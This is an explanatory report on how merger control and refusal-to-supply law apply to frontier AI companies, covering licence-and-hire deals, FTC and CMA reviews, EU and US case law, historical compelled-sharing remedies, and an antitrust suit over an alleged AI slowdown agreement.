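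Apple is in a similar position with Gemini. It has a huge number of users, weaker technology than its supplier, and models of its own in development. But it has been more careful than Yahoo about what its supplier gets in return. Siri doesn't advertise Google to its users, and Apple says it processes requests without storing users' data, so Google should gain less from the deal than it did from Yahoo's searches.

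Yahoo received only search results from Google, much as an API customer receives only answers. If it had not bought other search engines, it would have had no search engine of its own after four years of access. Apple can keep the models it has trained on Gemini's outputs, if its contract allows. However, Yahoo could buy a search engine almost as good as Google's for $235 million, while SpaceX paid $60 billion in stock for Cursor and still had to train the frontier model itself.

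## How merger control treats partnerships and hires

Merger control lets competition authorities examine deals between companies and block or change those that would harm competition. Whether it applies depends largely on a deal's legal form, and a company can often get much the same technology and people through more than one kind of deal. SpaceX had to notify the US authorities before it could close its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, while Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff and licensed its models without notifying them.

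### When a company must notify

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice of most acquisitions worth more than about $130 million, and then to wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. If an agency wants to look more closely, it sends a "second request" for documents, which can delay a deal by many months.

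The Act covers purchases of voting shares, assets and interests in businesses that are not corporations. A non-exclusive licence combined with job offers fits none of these categories, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), so many licence-and-hire deals need no filing. An exclusive licence is more likely to count as an asset, because the owner gives up the right to license the technology to anyone else.

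Minority stakes can also fall outside the Act. Non-voting shares don't count until the holder converts them into voting shares, and a stake in a limited liability company counts only if it gives the holder control. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited liability company until its 2025 restructuring.

A deal that needs no filing can still be illegal, and the agencies can sue after it closes. By then the companies may have combined their staff and technology, which makes the deal hard to undo. In November 2025, a court rejected the FTC's challenge to Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which had closed more than a decade earlier.

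Under EU merger rules, a company must notify the European Commission when it gains lasting control of another business and both have enough revenue. Under the main test, the companies must have combined worldwide revenue above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. An AI startup can be worth billions with almost no revenue, so its sale may not require notification.

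In the United Kingdom, most companies do not have to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a merger, but the CMA can open a case on its own initiative. It can act even when a company gains only "material influence" over another's commercial policy, which the law firm Weil describes as the lowest of three levels of control.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
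| Notification | Compulsory above the thresholds | Compulsory above the thresholds | Voluntary for most companies |
| Main size test | Value of the deal | Revenue of the companies | Target's UK revenue above £100 million (£70 million before 2025), or a combined 25% share of supply |
| Minority stake | Counts if the shares carry votes, except passive stakes of up to 10% | Counts if it gives control | Counts if it gives material influence |
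| Licence and hiring | Usually outside the rules if the licence is non-exclusive | Can count as a merger | Can count as a merger |

### What the FTC found inside three partnerships

The FTC can demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The companies' submissions ran only to September 2024, before Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement. The FTC also hid many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so the study often attributes a right to "at least one" partnership without naming it.

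According to the study's tally of public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. The investors got equity and a share of revenue, and the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. In at least one partnership, the developer had to offer a new model on its partner's cloud before releasing it through its own API.

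The study also found that "multiple" partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, a term that covers models, training methods and source code. The study covered only three partnerships, two of them with Anthropic, so Amazon, Google or both must have had some such access to Anthropic's technology. That access could be greater than their public announcements suggest, or it could just be that they hosted Claude.

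At least one cloud company could use its partner's outputs and planned to train its own models on them. The FTC withheld the company's name, but the description fits Microsoft, which trained its Phi models on text from OpenAI's models. One company called employees who worked inside the partner's teams "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology. This supports the idea that a licence to research methods is worth much less without the people who developed them.

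In the documents, one cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Executives at a cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" by paying for both internal development and a partner's. Partnerships can therefore help some companies catch up and give others a reason not to develop their own models.

FTC staff raised three concerns:

- **Access to chips and talent.** A cloud company that owns part of an AI developer might favour it over other customers when chips are scarce. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. The partnerships might also concentrate skilled staff in a few companies.
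- **The cost of switching.** Spending commitments and exclusive contracts can tie a developer to one cloud, and so can software written for one company's chips. OpenAI seems to have still been moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after it agreed to do so.
- **Confidential information.** Cloud companies could learn their partners' methods, finances and customer numbers, then use them to build competing products. One company's internal document described a risk that cloud companies would "clone" their partners' research.

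A company behind the frontier hopes to get confidential information from a partnership. Sharing that information harms the developer that supplies it, and perhaps other companies without such a partner. The shortage of chips is a more direct problem for small startups, which have no cloud company as an investor and little to offer one.

Switching cloud providers now looks like less of a problem for the leading developers. OpenAI can sell through any cloud, and Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The FTC staff did not analyse whether any of the partnerships broke the law, and their study has had little visible effect on enforcement. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the study's significance uncertain because the FTC had carried it out under the previous administration.

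### Five decisions in the UK

The CMA reviewed five AI deals between December 2023 and March 2025 and let all of them stand. It had to decide whether each deal was a merger within its powers and, if so, whether there was a realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition. It reached the second question only for Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
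|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but unlikely to harm competition |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Too small under the UK revenue and share-of-supply tests |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but had not moved up to control |

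According to the CMA's *Full text decision*, Microsoft had acquired enough of Inflection's business for the deal to be a merger, even though it had not bought the company. The CMA reasoned that the development team is at the core of any business that builds AI models. Computer Weekly quotes its conclusion that hiring a team with the right expertise can come under UK merger rules, even if the buyer gets nothing else. This is probably the most important principle in the five decisions, because a company cannot escape UK review just by hiring people instead of buying shares.

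The CMA cleared the deal seven weeks after formally opening the inquiry. CRA, an economics consultancy that worked on the case, gives two reasons in *CMA clear Microsoft’s hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review*. Many companies were competing to build general-purpose models, and Inflection's products put little pressure on their competitors.

In early 2024, Microsoft made a €15 million investment in the French AI developer Mistral that would convert into a stake of less than 1%. Microsoft also supplied computing power and sold Mistral's models on Azure. The CMA accepted that none of this gave Microsoft material influence. But as Weil points out, the CMA also explained how it would assess influence in AI partnerships, and it was willing to consider contracts as well as shares. A developer that could get computing power from only one company might have to follow that company's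 wishes even if the company owned none of its shares.

The CMA decided the two Anthropic cases on different grounds. Amazon's partnership fell outside its powers because Anthropic had too little UK revenue and the companies' combined share of supply was too low, so the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence. In Google's case, it considered influence and found none. Anthropic is much larger now than in 2024, so its size would probably no longer keep a similar deal outside the CMA's powers.

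The CMA's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI took much longer. The CMA asked for comments in December 2023, weeks after Microsoft helped bring Sam Altman back as OpenAI's chief executive. It believed that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, but UK law normally gives the CMA only four months after a completed merger becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation. It could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, a higher level of influence that would count as a new merger.

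After 15 months, the CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. Microsoft still had considerable influence, but it did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, and OpenAI had recently become less dependent on it for computing power. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the authority formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day. Nearly all the work came before the launch. Joel Bamford, who led the CMA's work on mergers, said the decision was not a clean bill of health for the partnership.

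Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* uses the case to draw lessons for partnerships in which control changes over time. An investor can gain influence gradually, and an authority that misses the early steps may never get another chance to intervene. The CMA was also assessing Microsoft's power over OpenAI, while Microsoft's licence gave it access to OpenAI's technology. Merger control might therefore not apply to a company that receives another developer's weights and methods but has no say in how that developer runs its business.

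The scrutiny may have influenced how companies designed their deals. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while several authorities were examining the partnership. The FTC notes that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI through regular meetings, so it probably lost little by giving up the seat.

### The Illumina judgment and national call-in powers

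The European Commission tried to review deals below its revenue thresholds through Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer deals to it. In 2021 it began accepting referrals from countries that had no power to review a deal under their own laws. It used this approach to block Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, from buying Grail, an American cancer-testing company with no revenue in Europe.

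In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission may not encourage or accept referrals from authorities that lack the power to examine the deal themselves, as Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition* explains. Seven countries that had asked the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection withdrew their requests after the judgment. The Commission said it regarded the deal as a merger but would not take a decision on it.

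Germany's competition authority also concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. German law allows review of deals involving startups with little revenue if the price is high enough, but the target must also have substantial operations in Germany. Inflection did not, so the authority could not review the deal either.

The Commission can also review deals below the EU thresholds through national call-in powers. These let a national authority demand notification of a deal that falls below its usual thresholds if it sees a risk to competition. The authority can then refer the deal to the Commission. Italy did this with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software helps customers share AI chips among different jobs. Run:ai had negligible revenue, according to EU Reporter, so the deal did not meet the EU thresholds. The Commission cleared it without conditions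 in December 2024.

Nvidia sued despite having won approval. In its application, summarised on EUR-Lex, Nvidia argues that Italy's powers are loosely defined and discretionary, and that accepting the referral breached the Illumina judgment. Boyce (2026) reports in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* that judges at a March 2026 hearing asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in in the Italian courts. Goodwin expected a judgment later that year.

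If Nvidia wins, the Commission will lose much of its remaining power over small deals, but countries with call-in powers could presumably still use them. A buyer might then face several national reviews instead of one in Brussels. The law firm Torys (2026) reports that the Commission is encouraging countries to refer licence-and-hire deals that fall below the thresholds.

The Commission is also changing how it judges the deals it does review. Its draft merger guidelines, published in April 2026, include an "innovation shield" under which purchases of startups and small research companies would usually raise no concern. The shield would not cover purchases by the largest company in a market or by a "gatekeeper" under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a group that includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

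Other parts of the draft guidelines are stricter. The Commission would treat minority stakes as a possible source of harm even when they give no control, and would consider whether a merger gives a company too much power over wages and working conditions. It planned to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026. The new guidelines would not change which deals companies have to notify, so a licence-and-hire deal outside the thresholds would still need a referral.

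### What US agencies did in 2026

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine whether companies should have notified it of licence-and-hire deals in AI. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) distinguishes this question from the concern that such deals may weaken young competitors even when nobody buys them. Press reports had already described inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI. None of these inquiries had led to a public challenge.

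The FTC's top antitrust official went further in March, saying that these deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting, according to Koenig (2026), in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*. The wording matters because, under HSR Rule 801.90, the agencies ignore any device meant to avoid notification and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

That purpose is hard to prove because a buyer can say that it wanted only certain people, had no use for the startup's customers, or needed to move fast. In March, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether Nvidia had structured its deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). In the $20 billion deal, Nvidia licensed the chip startup's technology and hired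 its leaders without a merger filing.

As of July, Goodwin knew of no US enforcement action against a licence-and-hire deal, and thought the agencies might consider a case difficult without evidence of deliberate avoidance. Ferguson said in June that billion-dollar deals of this kind made him "a little nervous" (MLex, 2026), but the FTC was still asking the public whether its reporting rules adequately covered them.

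In February a federal court in Texas struck down an expanded HSR form that had been in use for about a year, and companies went back to the older, shorter one. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Developments in U.S. Merger Enforcement* (2026) explains that the court saw little justification for burdening every company when most filings never lead to an intensive investigation. The form determines how much information companies must provide, so the ruling did not bring any new deals under the Act.

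A new FTC rule could extend merger reporting to licence-and-hire deals. In March the agency asked for comments on a new form and on whether to cover some deals that now escape reporting, including these. It told a court that it expected to propose a rule by the end of 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026). Washington and Colorado have also begun to require state filings for some mergers.

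SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed about two months after the companies signed the deal, which shows how quickly a conventional acquisition can pass. Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* (2026) reports that regulatory clearances proceeded on schedule. Two months leaves little time for an in-depth review, and no agency appears to have opened one. Grok 4.5 was already out when the deal closed, so blocking the purchase would not have undone SpaceX's largest measured gain.

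Nvidia's August deal with Poolside is harder to classify. The licence is non-exclusive and probably needed no filing, but Nvidia's stake of about 8% cost $1 billion, well above the HSR Act's threshold. If the shares carry voting rights, Nvidia might have to rely on the exception for passive stakes of up to 10% to avoid filing. The agencies have long regarded competing with a company as inconsistent with being a passive investor in it, and both Nvidia and Poolside develop open-weight models. HSR filings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia made one.

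The agencies' record suggests a filing would not necessarily have changed much. In the year to September 2025, they issued fewer second requests, challenged fewer deals and settled more often (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, 2026, *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*). Hoppe (2026) warns clients in *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ "Killer Acquisition" Scrutiny?* that regulators increasingly suspect large companies of buying AI startups to eliminate future rivals. The agencies may well be asking harder questions, but the outcomes so far do not show a crackdown.

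The FTC also had only two commissioners in July 2026, and they disagreed about whether IonQ, which makes quantum computers, could buy SkyWater without conditions. SkyWater manufactures chips that go into quantum computers, so the investigation was about the same kind of risk as a leader cutting off a rival's supply. WilmerHale's *The FTC’s Decision to Close Its Investigation in IonQ/SkyWater* (2026) explains that the tie left the FTC unable to challenge the deal.

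### Evasion or rescue

Critics argue that licence-and-hire deals are effectively mergers. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the FTC and the Justice Department not to let large technology companies avoid the usual reviews, warning of higher prices and less innovation. Torys adds that the startups left behind often lack the people and leadership to compete.

Defenders answer that many of these startups were running out of money and would have stopped competing anyway. A licence fee repays investors, the staff find work, and the product may survive. Ferguson gives this view some support. He attributes the popularity of such deals partly to the previous administration's hostility to ordinary acquisitions. If he is right, companies were avoiding a review process they thought was unreasonable.

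The Inflection deal is the best test, because the CMA examined its effects on competition. The CMA found that the deal was a merger, as critics would expect. It still cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor, which fits the defenders' view. Microsoft therefore probably avoided a delay in the United States rather than a prohibition. But the CMA could judge only Inflection's position then. Inflection's team had just trained a model close to GPT-4, and nobody knows what it would have built with another investor's money.

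The fate of the startups supports the critics on one point, since none of the early deals kept a startup alive as a frontier competitor. At best, the deals preserved some products and jobs. Windsurf did better than the others, but it was hardly a failing company.

Groq is the worst fit for the rescue argument. Investors had valued it at $6.9 billion in September 2025, and Nvidia agreed to pay about three times as much that December. Groq designed chips for running AI models and competed with Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market. An authority might still have approved the deal, but had much more reason to examine it closely than it did with Inflection.

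A startup's weakness is also a better argument for approving a deal than for exempting it from review. US and European authorities accept a "failing firm" defence, which lets a company buy a competitor that would otherwise go out of business, provided that no buyer less harmful to competition is available. The startup has to prove that these conditions are met, though, and its engineers may leave while it does so.

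A long merger review can end badly for a weak company. Amazon abandoned its planned purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 after the European Commission objected, and iRobot cut about a third of its staff. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, although strong competition and debt also contributed.

Requiring companies to notify regulators of the largest licence-and-hire deals would usually add 30 days, far less than the year and a half that iRobot spent waiting. Groq could probably have survived that delay, but it might have been too long for Windsurf, whose planned sale to OpenAI had just collapsed.

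## When the law can force a leader to give access

If a leader refuses to give a smaller developer access, the developer has to rely on the law on refusal to supply, since merger control applies to deals that both companies want. Courts in the United States and the European Union seldom force a firm to deal with a customer or rival. They normally consider doing so only if the firm dominates its market, and no single company clearly dominates the market for frontier models today.

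### The US rule

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, makes it illegal to monopolise a market. In the leading case on refusing to deal with a rival, one company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket to all four. The larger company kept demanding a bigger share of the money and then cancelled the ticket. Highlands tried to put together a substitute and in effect offered to buy the larger company's tickets at full retail price, but the larger company refused. Highlands' share of Aspen's skiing fell from about 20% to 11% in four years.

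A jury found for Highlands, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). Because the larger company had turned down profitable sales and offered no efficiency reason, the jury could conclude that it was accepting a short-term loss to weaken a competitor later.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) made such cases much harder to win. A 1996 law required Verizon, which ran New York's local telephone network, to let competitors use parts of it. Verizon left many of their orders unfilled, and regulators made it pay $13 million. A customer of one competitor then sued under the Sherman Act and lost. The Court reasoned that Verizon had shared its network only because the law required it to, so its failures did not suggest that it was giving up profitable business to hurt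 competitors. Verizon also did not sell these parts of its network to the public.

The Court was cautious because forced sharing can discourage both companies from investing, and making competitors negotiate may help them collude. Judges would also have to set prices and other terms, which the Court thought they were badly suited to do. It added that it had never recognised the "essential facilities" doctrine, under which some lower courts had made monopolists share things competitors could not do without.

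*Trinko* described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law forbids. Antitrust magazine notes that *Aspen* had been the key precedent on the subject in 1986, and that the Court reaffirmed *Trinko* five years after deciding it. Drawing on the two cases and on Collins (2014), a set of Yale lecture notes, a developer that sued a leader would have to show roughly that:

- the leader has monopoly power, or gains it by refusing;
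- the leader ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing;
- it gave up short-term profit, for example by turning down its own retail price;
- it had no normal business reason.

Cursor could have met the second condition when OpenAI gave notice in August 2026, because OpenAI had supplied it for nearly four years. The third condition would have been harder to meet. OpenAI stood to lose Cursor's payments, but Cursor's users could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices. The Aspen company, by contrast, refused to sell even at retail prices. A leader that is short of chips may also give up very little by refusing access.

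OpenAI also had a business reason, its fear that SpaceX would train competing models on its outputs. A court might have doubted that this was its only reason, but the Aspen company had offered no efficiency reason at all. In any case, Cursor would probably have failed to prove that OpenAI had monopoly power. US courts rarely find such power in a company with less than half of a market, and Cursor could still buy Claude.

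### The EU rule

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. EU courts usually presume that a company is dominant if its market share is 50% or more. The law firm Noerr's *Easier access to (non-)essential digital platforms and other facilities* (2025) calls *Bronner* (1998) the landmark case on refusing access. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with less than 4% of national daily circulation. He wanted to pay Mediaprint, a much larger publisher, to use its home-delivery service for newspapers, the only one that covered the whole country.

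The EU's Court of Justice said that Bronner would have to prove that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from his newspaper, that Mediaprint had no objective justification, and that the delivery service was indispensable. It was not indispensable if he could use the post, shops and kiosks instead. He also had to show that even a newspaper with a circulation like Mediaprint's could not afford to set up its own delivery service, so it was not enough that his newspaper was too small to support one.

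Most smaller AI developers would fail the same test. They may be unable to pay for a frontier training run, but a court following *Bronner* would ask whether a company as large as the supplier could pay for one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each trained frontier models.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), known as *Android Auto*, sets a lower standard for requiring some digital platforms to give access. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched an app that helped drivers find and reserve charging stations. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security and the cost of building a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

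Enel's app had done well without Android Auto, so access was not indispensable. The Court still held that refusing access could be an abuse, because Google had built the platform for other companies to use and access would have made the app more attractive to drivers. A dominant company in this position must build the missing template within a reasonable time, unless doing so is technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. It may charge an appropriate fee for the work. The Court left it to the Italian courts to apply these rules to Google.

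| | *Bronner* | *Android Auto* |
|---|---|---|
| What the dominant company refuses to share | Something it built for its own business | A digital platform it built for others to use as well |
| How much the other company must need it | It must be indispensable | It must make the company's product more attractive |
| Effect on competition | Likely to eliminate all competition from the company | Hinders competition from continuing or growing |
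| Possible justification | Any objective reason | Security or integrity of the platform, or technical impossibility |
| Closest AI equivalent | An internal-only model | A public API |

*Android Auto* is a promising precedent for a coding-tool company that a dominant leader refuses to serve, because an API exists so that other companies can build products on it. But Android Auto only displayed Enel's app, while a frontier model performs many of a coding tool's functions. A court might therefore treat the model as an input to the product and apply a stricter test.

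In an older case, *Commercial Solvents* (1974), a chemical company stopped selling a raw material to an existing customer because it had decided to make the finished drug itself. The Court held that a dominant supplier may not do this if the refusal risks eliminating all competition from the customer. A leader that sells model access to a coding tool company, launches its own tool and then cuts that company off would be in a similar position. But Cursor, a coding tool company, had other models to offer, including Grok, and was unlikely to be eliminated as a competitor.

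Security would be the leader's best defence under either EU case. If a model could help attackers break into power grids, a leader would have good grounds to check who was using it. Fear of distillation is a less obvious justification, since copied answers harm the leader's business, not the security of its API. A leader could still argue that it had an objective reason to refuse to supply a company that had broken its terms. OpenAI's December agreement with SpaceX would weaken that argument if OpenAI made it.

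Courts are least likely to order a leader to share models it uses only internally. Nobody outside has ever bought these models, so the leader has not ended an existing course of dealing or refused an offer at its retail price. In this respect, the models are much like the network parts that Verizon kept to itself. In the EU, a smaller developer would have to prove that the model was indispensable, which might become possible if one leader's internal model got so far ahead that no competitor could build anything comparable. The case for access would then be strongest, but so would the security objections.

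### When a supplier drops a customer

Even a developer with a good case would probably win too late. Enel asked for access in 2018 and waited until 2025 for a ruling from the Court of Justice, whereas OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days.

A court or authority can order a company to keep supplying while a case continues, and this is the remedy a smaller developer would need most. Italy's competition authority used this power in December 2025 to order Meta to suspend terms that would have kept competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp. It acted about two months after Meta announced the change. But the authority needed preliminary grounds for thinking Meta was dominant, and dominance is easier to show for WhatsApp in Italy than for any frontier model.

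The EU's rules on changing cloud providers help only customers who choose to leave, as Constantin noted, so they do not fill the gap. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a customer that wants to switch has to give at most two months' notice, and the provider normally has to complete the move within 30 days. From January 2027, the provider may not charge for the switch. None of these rules requires a provider to renew a contract or supply its next model. A departing customer can take its own data but has no right to the provider's weights.

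German law goes slightly further by protecting companies that depend on a supplier and have no sufficient and reasonable alternative, even if the supplier does not dominate its market. A startup that had built its whole product around one leader's model might qualify. But since it could rebuild the product around another model, a court might well order only a longer notice period.

### The Bell patents

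Governments have occasionally forced a leading technology company to share what it knew. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, whose Bell companies ran most of the country's telephones, for monopolising telephone equipment. It wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, the subsidiary that made the equipment. Under the settlement of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its roughly 7,800 existing patents for free to nearly any American company that asked. It also had to license future patents at reasonable royalties and stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

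Many of the patents had little to do with telephones, because Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, had done a great deal of basic and wartime research. Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used this variety to study where free licences helped. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents, since a patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on. For comparison, they counted citations to similar patents that belonged to other companies, matched by age, technology and earlier citations. Their estimate of the effect was

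effect = (change in citations to Bell's patents) − (change in citations to similar patents)

Suppose each group received 100 citations a year before the settlement, and afterwards Bell's received 110 and the others 94 (invented numbers). The estimated effect would be 10 − (−6) = 16 citations a year. Subtracting the other group's change removes trends that affected both groups, such as a general decline as patents age.

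In a 2017 version of the paper, the four economists estimated the real effect at about 17% over the first five years, or roughly 1,000 extra citations, mostly in patents from young and small companies. In the published version, they found that free licences led to a lasting increase outside telecommunications but had no measurable effect within it. AT&T still owned the local telephone companies, which bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a competing manufacturer could use Bell's inventions but had few customers.

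Patent citations are an imperfect measure, because some inventors cite patents they barely used and some valuable products never lead to a patent. But these flaws would not easily explain why the increase appeared in some industries and not in AT&T's own.

### Microsoft's server protocols

In March 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchanged messages. Companies used servers to log employees in and to share files and printers, and a server that did not work smoothly with Windows PCs was hard to sell. Sun Microsystems, which made competing servers, had complained in 1998 that Microsoft would not disclose the protocols. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to provide complete and accurate documentation, but did not require it to hand over its source code.

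| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2004 | The Commission orders disclosure within 120 days |
| December 2004 | An EU court refuses to suspend the order during Microsoft's appeal |
| July 2006 | The Commission fines Microsoft another €280.5 million because the documentation is still inadequate |
| September 2007 | The court upholds the 2004 decision |
| October 2007 | Microsoft offers the documentation for a single payment of €10,000 |
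| February 2008 | The Commission fines Microsoft €899 million for its earlier prices, which a court later cuts to €860 million |

Compliance therefore took three years and seven months instead of four months. Price was as much of an obstacle as documentation. Microsoft at first asked for almost 7% of a licensee's revenue from the products concerned, for the secret information and the patents together. In October 2007 it cut the charge for a patent licence to 0.4%. A company that did not need the patents could pay only €10,000.

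Sun, the first company to complain, gained mostly money, having settled with Microsoft for nearly $2 billion within weeks of the 2004 decision. The clearest beneficiary of the documentation was Samba, free software that lets other kinds of server work with Windows PCs. A foundation paid the €10,000 on its behalf in December 2007. Five years later, Samba released a version that could replace a Windows server in managing a network's users and passwords. This helped competitors, but it came almost nine years after the Commission's decision, when many companies were already moving such work to the cloud.

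Sharing was also slow in the United States, where a 2002 court judgment required Microsoft to license protocols. The court extended the judgment from 2007 to 2011, largely because the documentation was late and incomplete.

### Whether either remedy would suit frontier models

An order to hand over a particular model's weights would be nearly useless if compliance took as long as Microsoft's did. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only about three months, and Microsoft took about 14 times that long. By the time a smaller developer received the weights, it could have downloaded a much better open-weight model.

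A court could order a leader to supply its future models as well, but it would have to decide how soon after release the leader must share each one, at what price and with which safeguards. The U.S. Supreme Court has said judges should avoid this kind of continuing supervision. An order for API access would be simpler, because leaders already publish prices and standard terms, and a court could tell a leader to offer one customer what it offers everyone else. The two sides would still have disputes over reserved capacity and custom contracts. The smaller developer would also get only the access it could have bought as an ordinary customer, and would probably be subject to the same ban on building competing models.

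The Commission made Microsoft share the protocols needed to connect to its products, but did not make it give competitors a copy of Windows. An equivalent order today might require a leader to let other companies' models work in its coding tool or phone assistant. A smaller developer could reach more users that way, but its model would be no more capable.

Research methods resemble the Bell patents more closely, since a good way of preparing training data may remain useful after the first model trained with it is obsolete. But a patent describes its invention publicly, so a licensee mainly needs permission to use it. A leader's methods are secret, so a court would have to make its staff explain them. When AT&T began licensing the transistor voluntarily in 1952, it charged $25,000 as an advance on royalties and brought licensees' engineers in for days of lectures and factory visits. A leader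 acting under a court order would have little reason to teach as well as AT&T did. If the leader later won on appeal, the competitor's engineers would still know what they had been taught.

In the Bell case, AT&T's direct competitors gained nothing measurable from its patents because they could not get customers. A developer that lacks chips might likewise gain little from a leader's methods, while companies that used them in robotics or biology might gain more.

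Compelled sharing could also discourage research, as the Supreme Court warned in *Trinko*. Bell Labs kept producing important inventions after the 1956 settlement, but AT&T was a regulated monopoly with a dependable income. A leader that has to raise billions from investors might spend less on its next model if it expected to have to share it. Limiting an order to existing technology, as the settlement limited free licences to existing patents, reduces this problem, though investors might still expect another order later.

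### When leaders act together

A leader acting alone is mostly free to refuse a customer, but agreeing with other leaders to refuse one is much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even between companies without monopoly power. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to supply SpaceX, the agreement might be an illegal boycott. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Trinko* that joint refusals raise greater concerns and are also easier to remedy, because a court can order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms. It cited a 1945 case against the Associated Press, whose member newspapers could block local competitors from joining.

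Leaders therefore have to be careful when they exchange information about suspected distillers. One company can warn another about fake accounts, but it is safer for each to decide alone whether to ban the customer.

*Buist v. Anthropic* concerns agreements about how fast to improve AI. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety reasons. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded in agreement the same day. Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

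The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to improve more slowly gives subscribers less for their money. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want an injunction and triple damages, and that their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from antitrust law, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said it had already spent several weeks working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead.

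The plaintiffs oppose a private agreement among competitors. Their complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they do not object if each company decides by itself to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they accept the companies' right to ask the government for regulation.

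The plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. Executives who publicly endorse the same essay have not necessarily promised one another anything, and US courts dismiss complaints that show only similar behaviour. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace. The subscribers also have to show that the products they subscribe to are worse than they would otherwise have been. That will be difficult, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released better models since the essay.

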